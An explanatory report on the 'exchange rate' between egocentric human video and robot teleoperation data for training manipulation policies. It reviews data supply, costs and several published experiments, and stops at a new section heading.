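# How much robot demonstration data egocentric human video can replace

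## The shortage of robot data and how an exchange rate is measured

Robot manipulation means using robots to handle objects, such as picking up a cup, folding a shirt, or pushing a plug into a socket. Most systems now learn it by imitation. People demonstrate a task, often hundreds of times, and a neural network, called a policy, learns to turn camera images and an instruction into the movements that complete the task.

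The standard way to collect robot demonstrations is for a person to steer the robot, which is slow and expensive. First-person video of people working with their hands is cheaper and far more plentiful, but it shows human hands rather than a robot's. Its value to a robotics team depends on the exchange rate, which is the number of hours of robot demonstration data that one hour of human video replaces at equal robot performance. At a rate of 2, one hour of video replaces two hours of robot data, and at a rate of 0.1, ten hours of video replace one.

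### From human hands to robot movements

In teleoperation, a person moves a set of controls and the robot follows. Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that the recording holds the robot's state alongside its camera images. During training, the model takes in one moment of the recording and predicts the robot's next action, for instance as a set of joint angles. An algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between that prediction and what the robot did. The data fit the robot's abilities closely because the robot itself produced them. But every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and Potter believes that only a fraction of the recordings end up useful for training.

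Egocentric human video needs only a camera on the wearer's head, but it lacks the joint angles that a robot logs as it moves. Software has to estimate the action labels (the movements a model learns to predict) from the pixels afterwards. It first works out how the camera moved, since a turning head makes a still hand seem to sweep across the picture. It then estimates the 3D position of the wrist and fingers in each frame, removes the camera's motion, and joins the positions into a path. Finally, it maps the wrist's position and angle to those of the robot's gripper, and the pinch of the fingers to the gripper's opening and closing.

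*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls the results pseudo-action labels because they are estimates, not measurements. *EgoScale* (2026) used hand tracking to label 20,854 hours of video for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model already trained on images and text.

The labels are only as good as the tracking. Rick Zhuang, a director at the chipmaker NVIDIA, told Shao that trustworthy labels are hardest to produce where hands move subtly or objects are partly hidden (*In the Race for Robot Training Data*, 2026). Cameras also capture almost nothing about force and touch. For example, a video can show a seamstress adjusting cloth, but not how the seamstress felt whether it lay straight. A world-action model (WAM) partly gets around poor labels by predicting future video as well as actions, so it learns something from the footage itself.

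Even perfect labels would not close the embodiment gap, which is the difference in appearance, shape and movement between a human arm and hand and a robot's. Many robots have two rigid fingers instead of five soft ones. People also walk around, while a robot arm may be bolted to a table. If a policy has learned to rely on seeing a human hand, that cue will be missing from the robot's camera images.

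Researchers bridge the gap by mixing in robot data. In co-training, they train one policy on human and robot data together. Alternatively, they pretrain a model on a large, broad dataset, then post-train it on a smaller one to adapt it to a particular robot and its tasks. Ma and colleagues argue that pretraining benefits from coverage, meaning many scenes, objects and kinds of movement, while post-training benefits from alignment, meaning data from the same robot and cameras that will be used for the task. If that is right, human video should replace robot data mostly in pretraining.

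### How much data exists

The case that robot data is scarce starts with a comparison to language models. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of internet text, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the total stock of usable text at around 300 trillion tokens. Robotics has no such stock, as Potter points out, because nobody was already recording robot joint angles for other purposes.

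Existing robot data comes from deliberate collection campaigns. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 people spent 12 months collecting 350 hours across 564 scenes for DROID, a well-known public dataset. Ma and colleagues put the entire public supply of robot data at about 20,000 hours. They also list a pooled collection of about 35,000 hours, but it includes simulated robots. A single release of human data can be several times larger. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of manual labour, according to its dataset card. NVIDIA holds an internal corpus of a million hours, Human-1M, and has opened 100,000 of them, as O'Shei reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026), citing a post by the company.

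| Collection | Hours | How it came about | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot data** | | | |
| DROID | 350 | 50 collectors, 12 months | Amirian and colleagues |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | Fleet of 100 robots | Ma and colleagues |
| Data behind π0, a policy from the start-up Physical Intelligence | over 10,000 | Private fleet, seven robot platforms | Ma and colleagues |
| All public robot data | about 20,000 | Pooled releases | Ma and colleagues |
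| **Human video** | | | |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 camera wearers, daily life | Amirian and colleagues |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Factory and manual workers | *Egocentric-100K* |
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Web video, over 800,000 hours of it egocentric | Ma and colleagues |
| Human-1M | 1,000,000 | Internal to NVIDIA, 100,000 hours public | O’Shei |

Much of the difference comes from the number of people recording. DROID's collectors, who steered robots, averaged 7 hours of data each (computed). Build AI's workers, who wore head cameras, averaged 7.06 hours each, according to its card, but there were about 14,000 of them and none needed a robot.

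Public datasets hold only part of the world's robot data. *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026), an article in the trade publication Gasgoo, estimates that the world has a few hundred thousand hours of usable, high-quality real-robot data. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) gives 500,000 hours for high-quality "embodied interaction data", a looser category. Both figures are rough, but the exchange rate needed for video to match the robot supply depends heavily on which total is used. HumanNet's 800,000 egocentric hours would equal the public robot supply at a rate of only 0.025 (computed), but would need a rate of about 0.6 to equal 500,000 hours (computed). Both calculations assume that the last hour of video is worth as much as the first.

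That assumption is doubtful. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has said that one video repeated 100,000 times may add up to 100,000 hours but adds little information. Amirian and colleagues cite evidence that a policy keeps getting better at handling new conditions as its training data covers more environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stop helping. The table above gives equal weight to the first hour recorded in a kitchen and the hundredth.

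Meanwhile, the supply of human video is growing very fast. The start-up Memories.ai told Shao that its network recorded over a million hours in one month. But much raw footage never becomes training data. Amirian and colleagues discard recordings in which the hands are mostly out of frame, cut passages where the wearer isn't doing the task, and remove children, strangers' faces and private documents.

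Not everyone accepts that more data of these kinds will be enough. In a Rest of World report that Scroll republished, Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, called it "very unproven" that teleoperation data and egocentric video could produce robots able to work anywhere.

### What an hour costs

Teleoperation has a large fixed cost. Even ALOHA, a robot setup known for being cheap, costs about $20,000 per station, according to Ma and colleagues, excluding operator pay and scene setup.

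The most useful figures for cost per hour come from China, where both kinds of data are sold. Teleoperation data sell for roughly 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, and data from portable equipment without a robot for 100 to 300, according to 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an investigation for the business site Huxiu. These are selling prices, which may be above or below the cost of producing the data.

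The people who do the filming get much less. A sewing factory in the same investigation pays its workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to keep a camera on while they work. One crowdsourcing platform pays 20 to 45 yuan, but only for footage that passes review. 易 filmed about 30 minutes of tasks such as wiping tables for the platform, which accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan.

Preparing video for robot training may well cost more than filming it. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of video costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). It is unclear whether the 500 to 700 yuan includes capture, but either way it is well above the 100 to 300 yuan at which portable data sell. The expert may have had custom orders in mind, which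 could explain the difference. EconoTimes describes buyers who specify the lighting, the background and even particular movements, while bulk footage of housework doesn't have to meet such requirements.

Ma and colleagues are more optimistic about preparing the video, which they treat as work that software can take over at a one-time computing cost. Zhuang thinks people must still review ambiguous labels. If people must check every hour of footage, human video loses much of its price advantage.

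### Defining the rate

Let P(r, h) be the performance of a policy trained on r hours of robot data and h hours of human video. P could be the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task, or it could be the validation action loss, which is the error in predicting recorded robot movements held out of training, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

Suppose a team has r robot hours and adds h human hours. To find what the video was worth, ask how many extra robot hours, x, would have brought the same improvement:

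P(r + x, 0) = P(r, h)

**Equal-performance rate** = x / h

This is an average over the whole batch of video. A team deciding what to record next wants to know about the next hour instead:

**Marginal rate** = (gain in P from one more human hour) / (gain in P from one more robot hour)

The two can differ a lot. Here is an invented example. Let the success rate, in percent, be

P(r, h) = 5 × √(r + 4√h)

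so that video helps, but each hour of it helps less than the one before. With 60 robot hours and 100 human hours, the expression under the outer root is 60 + 40 = 100, and the robot succeeds 50% of the time. Without video the team would need 100 robot hours to reach 50%, which is 40 more than it has. So x = 40 and the equal-performance rate is 40 / 100 = 0.4. At that same point, one more robot hour adds about 0.25 percentage points and one more human hour about 0.05. The marginal rate is 0.2, half the average.

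Measuring x requires the robot-only curve, which means training several policies on different amounts of robot data alone. Many experiments train just one or two. If the curve levels off below P(r, h), no amount of extra robot data can reach that performance, and the rate has no finite value. Where the curve is shallow, a small error in measured performance causes a large error in the rate. If the 50% in the example were off by up to five points in either direction, the rate could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.61.

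Changing the scale of P, for example by squaring the success rate or taking its logarithm, affects neither exchange rate, because both depend only on which combinations of data perform equally well. Switching to a different measure can change them, since the policy with the lower action loss does not always complete more tasks.

### Hours, demonstrations and money

The exchange rate also depends on whether data is measured in demonstrations or hours. To use invented numbers again, a person might fold a shirt in 20 seconds, while an operator steering a robot takes 60. If one human demonstration improves the policy as much as one robot demonstration, the rate is 1 when measured by demonstration but 3 when measured by hour, only because the person is faster. That speed is an advantage for anyone paying by the hour, but it doesn't mean the policy learns more from each human demonstration. Experiments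 like EgoMimic compare the two sources over equal collection time, so their results include the speed advantage.

For money, let c_h be the cost of a usable hour of human video, with preparation and rejected footage included, and c_r the cost of a usable hour of robot data. Human video is the cheaper way to reach a given performance when

exchange rate > c_h / c_r

At 易's prices the right-hand side is between 0.1 and 0.6 (computed), so video can pay off even if an hour of it replaces well under an hour of robot data. If video instead costs the 500 to 700 yuan given by the ChinaTalk expert, the threshold rises to between 0.5 and 1.4 (computed), or 0.6 to 1.6 if capture is an additional cost. This comparison is rough because it sets a cost against a selling price, but it is enough to make the case for human video a close one.

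The average and marginal rates can lead to opposite decisions. If an hour of video for the invented policy costs 0.3 times as much as a robot hour, the batch of 100 human hours was worth buying, since the average rate of 0.4 is more than 0.3. But the marginal rate had already dropped to 0.3 after about 44 hours, and after that the money would have been better spent on robot data.

### Substitutes, complements and fair comparisons

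Two kinds of data are substitutes if one can replace the other. In the simplest case, every hour of human video is worth k robot hours, whatever data the policy has already been trained on, and both rates equal k everywhere. Two kinds of data are complements if each makes the other more useful. For example, suppose a policy could learn from video what a finished task looks like, but could learn how to move the arm only from robot data. With no robot data, it would fail however much video it had. With 50 robot hours, an hour of video might be worth three more robot hours, but no amount of video could replace the original 50.

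An equal-performance rate measures how much robot data video saves beyond the r hours already there. It doesn't show that those r hours are dispensable, so it is a mistake to quote a rate of 2 or 3 as though robots could leave the process. Zhuang advises robot developers that human video works best alongside robot demonstrations and simulation. NVIDIA's own practice is consistent with this. According to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, its GR00T 2 model trained on about 403,000 hours of human video and also on 23,500 hours of teleoperation, more than the whole public supply. Physical Intelligence found in a direct test that robot pretraining changes how useful human video is. Any report of a rate should therefore give r, and r has to include the robot hours used to train any pretrained model that the experiment starts from.

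A fair estimate also keeps the policy design fixed. If the version with human video also gets a larger network or an extra training stage, the rate includes gains that did not come from the video. EconoTimes makes this point about *EgoScale*, which also trained on matched human and robot demonstrations and then on robot tasks, so its gains do not show what human video can do alone.

Finally, an exchange rate needs to be reported with its test conditions, because one policy can have quite different rates in different tests. In-distribution tests use conditions that the robot training data cover, while out-of-distribution tests introduce new objects, scenes or tasks. An extra hour of robot data from the same laboratory may help a lot on in-distribution tests but hardly at all on out-of-distribution tests, where an hour of video from other people's kitchens helps more.

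Ma and colleagues designed their comparison around these requirements. They pretrained the same world-action model on either 5,000 hours of human video or 5,000 hours of robot data, then post-trained both versions on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. They tested both on held-out recordings of those 15 tasks and on 25 tasks that were absent from post-training. The version pretrained on human video did better, so the exchange rate in that setting is above 1. Measuring how far above would require a robot-only run with enough additional data to match the human-video version.

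## Experiments that match collection time on single tasks

The simplest way to estimate how much robot data human video can replace is to record people doing one task for an hour, teleoperate a robot through the same task for an hour, and compare how much each hour of data improves the policy. The experiments closest to this use at most a few hours of data per task. Their results apply to teaching a robot a particular task, and hardly at all to broad pretraining.

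### How EgoMimic combines human and robot data

*EgoMimic* (2024), a Georgia Tech project by Kareer, Patel and colleagues, introduced the claim that an hour of hand data is more useful than an hour of robot data. It makes human recordings resemble robot recordings as closely as possible, then trains one policy on both.

The demonstrator and the robot both wear Project Aria glasses, 75-gram research glasses from Meta. A wide front camera films the scene while two side cameras track the head and hands, even when the hands leave the front camera's view. On the robot, the glasses sit about where a person's eyes would be, above two light arms roughly the size of human ones. The robot also has a camera on each wrist, which provides views that the human data lacks.

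The software then puts the hand and gripper movements in a shared frame of reference. To cancel out the wearer's head movements, it re-expresses the hand's path over the next few moments relative to where the camera is at the start. It does the same for the path of the robot's gripper.

Hands and grippers still cover different ranges, especially from left to right. The software normalises each source separately, subtracting that source's own average and dividing by its own standard deviation:

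a′ = (a − mean of source) / (standard deviation of source)

It also blacks out the human or robot arm in every image and draws a red line in its place to show which way the arm points.

Both sources then pass through the same network, which ends in two output heads. One head predicts where the hand or gripper will go and learns from both sources. The other predicts the robot's joint angles and learns only from robot data. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

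loss = human position error + robot position error + robot joint error

Only the joint head controls the robot, because these arms move unreliably when commanded by gripper position instead of joint position. Human video doesn't train this head, but it helps by improving the shared layers beneath it. Without robot data, the joint head would have nothing to train on, so EgoMimic can reduce the need for robot data but can't remove it.

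### What an hour was worth in EgoMimic

Kareer and colleagues compared adding human data with adding robot data on one task. The robot puts a small plush toy in a bowl, tips the toy out, and repeats for 40 seconds, earning points for each step. The baseline is ACT, a widely used imitation policy that predicts a short sequence of movements at once.

| Policy | 2 robot hours | 3 robot hours | 2 robot hours and 1 human hour |
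|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 39 | 74 | – |
| EgoMimic | 68 | no result | 128 |

The human hour added 60 points to EgoMimic, and the third robot hour added 35 to ACT. Dividing one by the other, as in the formula for the marginal rate, gives

60 / 35 ≈ 1.7 (computed)

Robot data comes out ahead when the gain is measured per demonstration instead of per hour. An hour yielded 1,400 human demonstrations but 135 robot ones, so each human demonstration added about 0.04 points and each robot demonstration about 0.26. One robot demonstration was worth about six human ones (computed).

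The 1.7 figure is weak because the table has no score for EgoMimic at 3 robot hours, so the figure compares a gain for one policy with a gain for another. It is right if the third robot hour would have given EgoMimic the same 35 points that it gave ACT. But if EgoMimic's score had risen by the same proportion as ACT's, about 90%, it would have reached 129, and the human hour would have been worth almost exactly one robot hour (computed). The experiment gives no evidence for one assumption over the other.

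The paper's more prominent comparison, EgoMimic's 128 points against ACT's 74, is less useful for estimating how much robot data human video can replace. EgoMimic already led ACT by 29 points when both had 2 hours of robot data and no human data, which is more than half of the final 54-point gap. Kareer and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's design accounts for some of the improvement.

The same problem affects the widely quoted gains of 34 to 228% over ACT across three tasks. The gains over EgoMimic trained without human data are 10 to 88%. The bowl task has the largest gain over both baselines. In the other two tasks, human data raised the success rate from 73% to 88% for folding a shirt and from 28% to 30% for packing groceries.

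The benefit of the hour of human video also depended heavily on how it was processed. When the human data was used without separate normalisation, the bowl score was 79, only 11 points above the policy trained without human data. Without the masks and red lines, the score was 95, a gain of 27 points. Dividing these gains by ACT's 35 points gives exchange rates of about 0.3 and 0.8 (computed). The hour of video was the same each time, so an exchange rate reflects the training method as much as the kind of data.

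### Training with no robot data

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used no robot data in *HumanEgo*. Their policies, built at the University of Maryland, learn from people wearing Aria glasses and then run directly on a robot.

The software erases the person's arm from each frame, fills in the background, and draws a virtual gripper where the thumb and index finger were. It also estimates the position and angle of every object and hand, and gives the policy a list of their relative positions. On the robot, a depth camera and the arm's joint readings supply the same kind of list. The policy outputs a path for the gripper, and a conventional controller converts it into joint movements.

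*HumanEgo* measures performance against collection time on a task in which the robot picks up a croissant and puts it on a plate. The HumanEgo method succeeded in 57.5% of 40 trials with 8 minutes of human video, while ACT succeeded in 52.5% with 30 minutes of teleoperation. The paper describes this as a 3.75-fold reduction in collection effort (30 / 8).

That comparison changes the policy as well as the data, but this time there is a control. When Wang, He and colleagues trained their own policy on 30 minutes of teleoperation, it reached 65%, against 95% on 30 minutes of human video. The exchange rate follows from how much video it takes to reach 65%. Eight minutes was not enough, so the rate is below 3.75. A straight line between the results at 8 and 30 minutes crosses 65% at about 12.4 minutes, which gives

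30 / 12.4 ≈ 2.4 (computed)

Learning curves usually rise quickly and then flatten, so the real crossing may come somewhat earlier and the rate may be somewhat higher. Chance could change the rate more, because a score of 65% (26 successes in 40 trials) is compatible with a true success rate from about 50% to 78%. That range alone would allow an exchange rate between about 1.5 and 4.3 (computed). Human video almost certainly beat teleoperation on this task, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

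A second test kept total collection time at 30 minutes and varied the shares of human and robot data. Success rose from 65% with only robot data to 72.5%, 77.5%, 90% and 95% as the human share increased to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Wang, He and colleagues conclude that robot data makes the policy worse and that HumanEgo users should not collect any.

The overall trend is convincing, but the last step, from 90% to 95%, isn't, because it is a difference of two trials out of 40 per mix. The test also swaps robot minutes for human minutes, so it can't show that adding robot data does harm. The 90% policy had only 22.5 minutes of human video, which alone would reach about 82% by the straight line above (computed), so the robot data may have helped.

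HumanEgo's results also depend on unusually good hand tracking. The side cameras on the Aria glasses film the hands from two angles and can measure depth. Wang, He and colleagues used the same 30 minutes of croissant demonstrations with three trackers that work from a single camera. Success fell from 95% to 45%, 32.5% and 0%. These trackers misjudged depth by 5 to 11 centimetres, so the policy never learned a consistent grasp. Even with the best of the three, success was well below the 65% that the same policy achieved with teleoperation, so the exchange rate was below 1.

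That matters for the large video collections, many of which come from single cameras. Amirian and colleagues recorded their 10,124 hours with one phone on each contributor's head. HumanEgo's demonstrators also begin each recording by moving their heads for about a second so the software can locate the objects in 3D, which people filming their ordinary work have no reason to do.

HumanEgo assumes that objects stay still until someone grasps them, and then move rigidly with the hand. It estimates each object's pose once and then infers it from the hand or gripper. If an object slips, or the task requires turning it between the fingers, the estimate is wrong. HumanEgo's precision levels off at about 1 centimetre.

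### Why DexWild needed robot data

In *DexWild*, Tao, Srirama and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Carnegie Mellon team recorded 9,290 human demonstrations in 93 environments and 1,395 robot demonstrations, over five tasks. The people wore motion-capture gloves with cameras on the palms, and the robot hand had cameras in the same places. The study addresses the same question of whether recordings of human hands can replace robot data, although it didn't use head-camera video.

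| Training data | Scenes in the robot data | Scenes only in the human data |
|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 64.7% | 28.5% |
| Human only | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| 1 part robot, 2 parts human | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| 1 part robot, 5 parts human | 54.5% | 50.9% |

The policy trained only on human data approached objects sensibly but could not manipulate them. Training on a mix of human and robot data worked far better than training on either alone, but performance fell when the ratio changed from 1:2 to 1:5.

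Performance fell in the last row because human data had too much weight in training. The ratios describe how often each source appears in a training batch, not how much data the team collected. When Tao and colleagues held the robot data fixed and increased the human data from a fifth of the set to all of it, average performance rose from 28.7% to 67.8% and was still climbing.

In another of their tests, robot and human data clearly complemented each other. They trained a policy on robot demonstrations of using a spray bottle and human demonstrations of pouring, with no robot demonstrations of pouring. The policy succeeded at pouring 94% of the time, compared with 0% when trained on the robot data alone and 11% when trained on the human data alone.

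Differences in what each policy receives as input probably explain why HumanEgo worked without robot data and DexWild did not. Poor tracking does not explain it, since DexWild's gloves measure the fingers directly. DexWild's policy receives palm-camera images and a record of its own recent movements, and has to learn how those relate to the object in front of it. HumanEgo's policy receives the positions of hands and objects directly, so the robot data in DexWild seems to serve the same purpose as HumanEgo's engineered inputs. When Wang, He and colleagues removed these positions on a plant-watering task and trained on unedited human images alone, success was 7.5%, about as bad as DexWild's human-only policy. Restoring the positions raised it to 85%.

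The robot's hand also matters. HumanEgo reduces a human hand to a two-finger gripper that is either open or closed, while DexWild has to set 17 joints. DexWild sets them so that the robot's fingertips land where the person's did, but two differently shaped hands can put their fingertips in the same places and still grip a bottle differently. Robot demonstrations show which grips work. Nobody has tried DexWild's tasks with HumanEgo's inputs, so it is unclear which difference matters more. *Human-as-Humanoid* (Lin, 2026) addresses the harder problem of converting human demonstrations into actions for humanoids with many joints.

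Results from a walking humanoid fall between the two. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, trained EgoHumanoid on 100 robot episodes, 300 human episodes, or both. In places absent from the robot data, the human-only policy averaged 71 out of 100 (computed) and the robot-only policy 31. The human-only policy completed the first walking step of every task in all trials and put a pillow on a bed in 95% of trials, but it completed a later walking step with two consecutive turns in only 45%. When it had to grasp a toy from a shelf after pushing a cart there, it succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 15% for the robot-only policy and 60% for the policy trained on both.

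Precision is therefore only part of the explanation, since HumanEgo reached 87.5% on a cup-stacking task with about a centimetre of tolerance. The EgoHumanoid result also needs a caveat about r, the robot hours already in use. All three policies started from π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had already trained on robot data, so even the "human-only" policy had been trained partly on robot data.

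### Speed and variety

Much of human video's advantage per hour comes from people being faster than teleoperated robots. *MimicPlay* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most extreme figure. It equates 10 minutes of human play, in which people freely handle the objects in a scene, with about 3 hours of teleoperation. At that ratio, an hour of play replaces about 18 hours of teleoperation.

The factor of 18 appears to reflect a difference in speed, not a result about learning. A person finished the task in 5 seconds, while teleoperation took 90 seconds, 18 times as long. In the comparison, the other methods received 10 extra minutes of robot data, not 3 hours.

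*MimicPlay* contains some evidence for a high rate. On long kitchen tasks, the policy completed 47% of trials with 20 robot demonstrations per task plus the 10 minutes of play, and 40% with 40 robot demonstrations per task and no play. The play therefore replaced at least 60 robot demonstrations across the three tasks. Those would take 90 minutes to collect at 90 seconds each, so the rate is about 9 or more (computed). But two fixed cameras filmed the play in the robot's own kitchen, so it matched the robot's setting much more closely than ordinary egocentric video would. Kareer and colleagues modified the method for single tasks, and their version scored below ACT at both folding shirts and packing groceries, despite having the human data.

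Speed varies widely from task to task:

| Task | Source | Human demonstration (seconds) | Robot demonstration (seconds) | Ratio (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long kitchen task | *MimicPlay* | 5 | 90 | 18 |
| Toy in bowl | Kareer and colleagues | 2.6 | 27 | 10 |
| Pouring | Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy* | 4.9 | 37 | 7.6 |
| Average of five tasks | Tao and colleagues | 18 | 84 | 4.7 |
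| Packing groceries | Kareer and colleagues | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| Four table-top tasks | *HumanEgo* | 30–40 | 60–70 | 1.5–2.3 |
| Loading a cart | Shi and colleagues | 90 | 104 | 1.2 |

Recording human video saves the least time when a demonstration involves a lot of walking or resetting. Grocery demonstrations were slow to collect because someone had to unpack the bag each time.

Human demonstrations are quick to collect because people move fast, but that speed can make the data less useful for training. Qiu and colleagues, who trained a humanoid on recordings from people wearing virtual-reality headsets, had to slow the human movements down fourfold before training. In one grasping test, the policy succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with the slowed data and 1 of 10 without the slowdown.

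A higher speed ratio also doesn't guarantee a higher exchange rate. People were ten times faster at the bowl task, yet the rate was somewhere around 1 to 1.7. In HumanEgo they were about twice as fast, and the rate was about 2.4. One human demonstration was worth between 1.4 and 2.4 robot demonstrations in HumanEgo (computed), but a sixth of one in EgoMimic. The HumanEgo range is wide because the paper reports 60 to 70 seconds per robot demonstration but also about 45 demonstrations in 30 minutes, or 40 seconds each.

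Variety may explain some of this. If extra demonstrations in the same setting soon stop helping, then 1,400 repetitions with three bowls and five toys should be highly redundant. Wang, He and colleagues found that their human demonstrations covered more object positions and more varied movement shapes than their teleoperated ones, and had smoother motion and less idle time.

Variety also helps to explain where human data helps most. On tests resembling the robot's training conditions, adding human data raised Qiu and colleagues' policy from 42 successes in 60 attempts to 49. On new backgrounds, objects and positions, it raised the policy from 59 successes in 170 attempts to 101. EgoMimic likewise folded shirts of unseen colours 85% of the time, compared with 25% for ACT. Shi and colleagues held the number of demonstrations fixed and varied only how many places the human ones came from. In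 a place that appeared in neither the human nor the robot data, the average score was 57.5 with no human data, 75 with human data from one place, and 82.5 with human data from three.

These out-of-distribution tests don't yield exchange rates, because none of them gave a robot-only policy the same extra collection time. The two experiments that do yield rates, with the bowl and the croissant, mostly tested conditions that the robot data already covered. Human video probably has a higher exchange rate in unfamiliar places than the 1 to 2.4 found in those two experiments, at least compared with more robot data from the same laboratory.

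## Physical Intelligence's test of how robot pretraining changes the value of human video

EgoMimic and HumanEgo trained a policy on one task at a time. Physical Intelligence started with π0.5, a VLA already trained on demonstrations from many robots, tasks and homes. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, who was also first author of EgoMimic, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) added a few hours of human video to its training and tested whether the benefit depended on the robot data the model had already learned from. They published an expanded version at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026.

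### Treating a person as one more robot

π0.5 can learn from several kinds of robot at once, so the study simply adds people as another kind. The demonstrators wear an iPhone on the head and a small camera on the palm side of each wrist, where it has a clear view of the object. Software tracks the head and 17 points on each hand. From the palm, middle finger and ring finger it calculates a position and angle, which stand in for those of a gripper. The model then learns to predict how that pose will change over the next few moments, exactly as it does for a robot.

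People annotate both the human and robot recordings with written subtasks, such as "pick up the spice bottle", which the model also learns to predict. Training includes nothing else to align the human data with the robot data, with no masks over the arms and no extra training objective.

The human data doesn't include gripper actions, because Kareer and colleagues found it too hard to judge how far a hand is open while it holds something. The model learns to open and close the gripper from robot data only, so this recipe, like EgoMimic, still needs some robot data.

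In post-training, half of the examples are human video of the new situation and half are robot data from the most similar existing task. For example, the robot data shows a robot putting eggs into cartons, while the human video shows people sorting the eggs by colour.

### What the human video added

The tests used situations that only the human video had shown:

| Task | New in the human video | Hours of video | Without video | With video |
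|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting three bottles on a spice rack | The kitchen | 3 | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| Bussing (clearing a table) | Some of the objects | 3 | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | The sorting rule | 5 | 57% | 78% |

The spice and dresser figures are success rates. The bussing figure is the share of nine items that end up in the right bin, and the egg figure is sorting accuracy, for which random placement would give about 50%. Kareer and colleagues added a fifth task for the conference version. The robot sorts tools into a toolbox and latches the lids, and human video raised its progress score on this task by 59 points.

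Physical Intelligence's post about the study, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), describes the overall gain as roughly twofold. That fits the spice and dresser tasks, but bussing improved by only about a fifth (computed).

The conference version also distinguishes reasoning failures, where the robot attempts the wrong step or puts something in the wrong place, from dexterity failures, where it attempts the right thing but misses the grasp or fumbles.

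| Task | Reasoning failures, without and with video | Dexterity failures, without and with video |
|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | 39%, 6% | 29%, 23% |
| Dresser | 62%, 23% | 12%, 26% |
| Bussing | 39%, 13% | 61%, 65% |
| Eggs | 52%, 50% | 43%, 15% |

In three of the four tasks, the video mainly taught the robot what to do. Dexterity failures on the dresser even rose, probably because more attempts got far enough to fail that way. The exception was the egg task, where the policy with human video placed four more of the twelve eggs correctly. If both policies had placed every egg, the rise in accuracy from 57% to 78% would account for only about 2.5 of those four (computed), so the rest must have come from getting more eggs into the cartons.

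Human video improved the robot's predicted movements as well as its written subtasks. The robot ran the bussing and egg tasks without a separate subtask planner, so the benefit there must have come from better movement predictions. On the spice and dresser tasks, the robot did best when both the planner and the movement model had learned from human video. When only the planner had, the robot would receive the right instruction but then, for example, reach for a bottle already on the tray.

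### The same video on six different models

The central experiment repeats these tests from six starting models. The first had trained only on images and text. The next four had also trained on 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the combinations of scene and task in the company's data for the test robots, which have arms made by ARX. The sixth was the full π0.5, whose training data also includes many other robots. Kareer and colleagues post-trained each model with and without human video, and measured the video's benefit as the difference in score.

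Human video did not help at 0 and 25%, but it brought clear gains at 75 and 100%, and adding the data from other robots increased those gains further. On the dresser task, the video did not help at any level up to 50% and may have done some harm.

Egg sorting shows the pattern most clearly. Without human video, the score stopped improving after about 60% of the pretraining data, according to Physical Intelligence. None of the pretraining data showed eggs being sorted by colour, so adding more didn't teach the model that rule. With human video, the score kept improving because the extra robot data helped the model learn from the video.

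Robot data and human video are therefore complements. The same five hours of egg video had a marginal rate of about zero on a weakly pretrained model and a substantial one on π0.5. The experiment used 14 hours of human video for its four main tasks (computed), in addition to a private collection of robot data. The study doesn't give the size of that collection in hours, but the earlier π0 was trained on more than 10,000 hours of data.

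### How much robot data the video replaced

To estimate how much robot data human data can replace, Kareer and colleagues collected data for three of the tasks on the target robot. For the egg and dresser tasks, "comparable amounts" of human and robot data produced similar performance. If "comparable" means equal hours, one hour of human data replaced about one hour of robot data on those two tasks.

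The paper doesn't give the number of robot hours, and matching human and robot data by number of demonstrations instead of hours would give a different answer. Each human task had roughly 200 to 600 demonstrations in 3 to 5 hours, so a demonstration in one of the three-hour tasks took about 18 to 54 seconds (computed). If robot demonstrations took twice as long, matching by number would equate each hour of human video with about two hours of robot data.

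The small number of trials adds more uncertainty. Each result comes from 20 to 40 trials, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 8 to 11 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 11 to 16 points (computed). On the dresser task, the total gain from human video was 25 points. Even if both policies had 3 hours of data and performance rose linearly, an exchange rate between about 0.4 and 1.6 would be within one standard error (computed).

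For bussing, the robot data was clearly better. The paper reports 65% with data from the target robot and 25% with "human data alone". The 25% is puzzling because the main experiment reports 53% without human video and 63% with it. If the 25% came from the same mix of human and robot data, adding the video would have cut the score by more than half. The word "alone" suggests that this policy was trained without the usual robot data for bussing, which would explain the low score, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Either way, the rate for bussing is below 1, but we can't tell from these scores how far below.

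The rate also depends on which robot data the video replaces. For egg sorting, an hour of video was worth about an hour of egg sorting by the target robot. The same video has no finite rate against additional general pretraining data, because the score with robot data alone had levelled off below the score with video. A team can expect a few hours of video of a new task to replace a few hours of teleoperation on that task, but not the general pretraining data.

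### Human video compared with another robot's data

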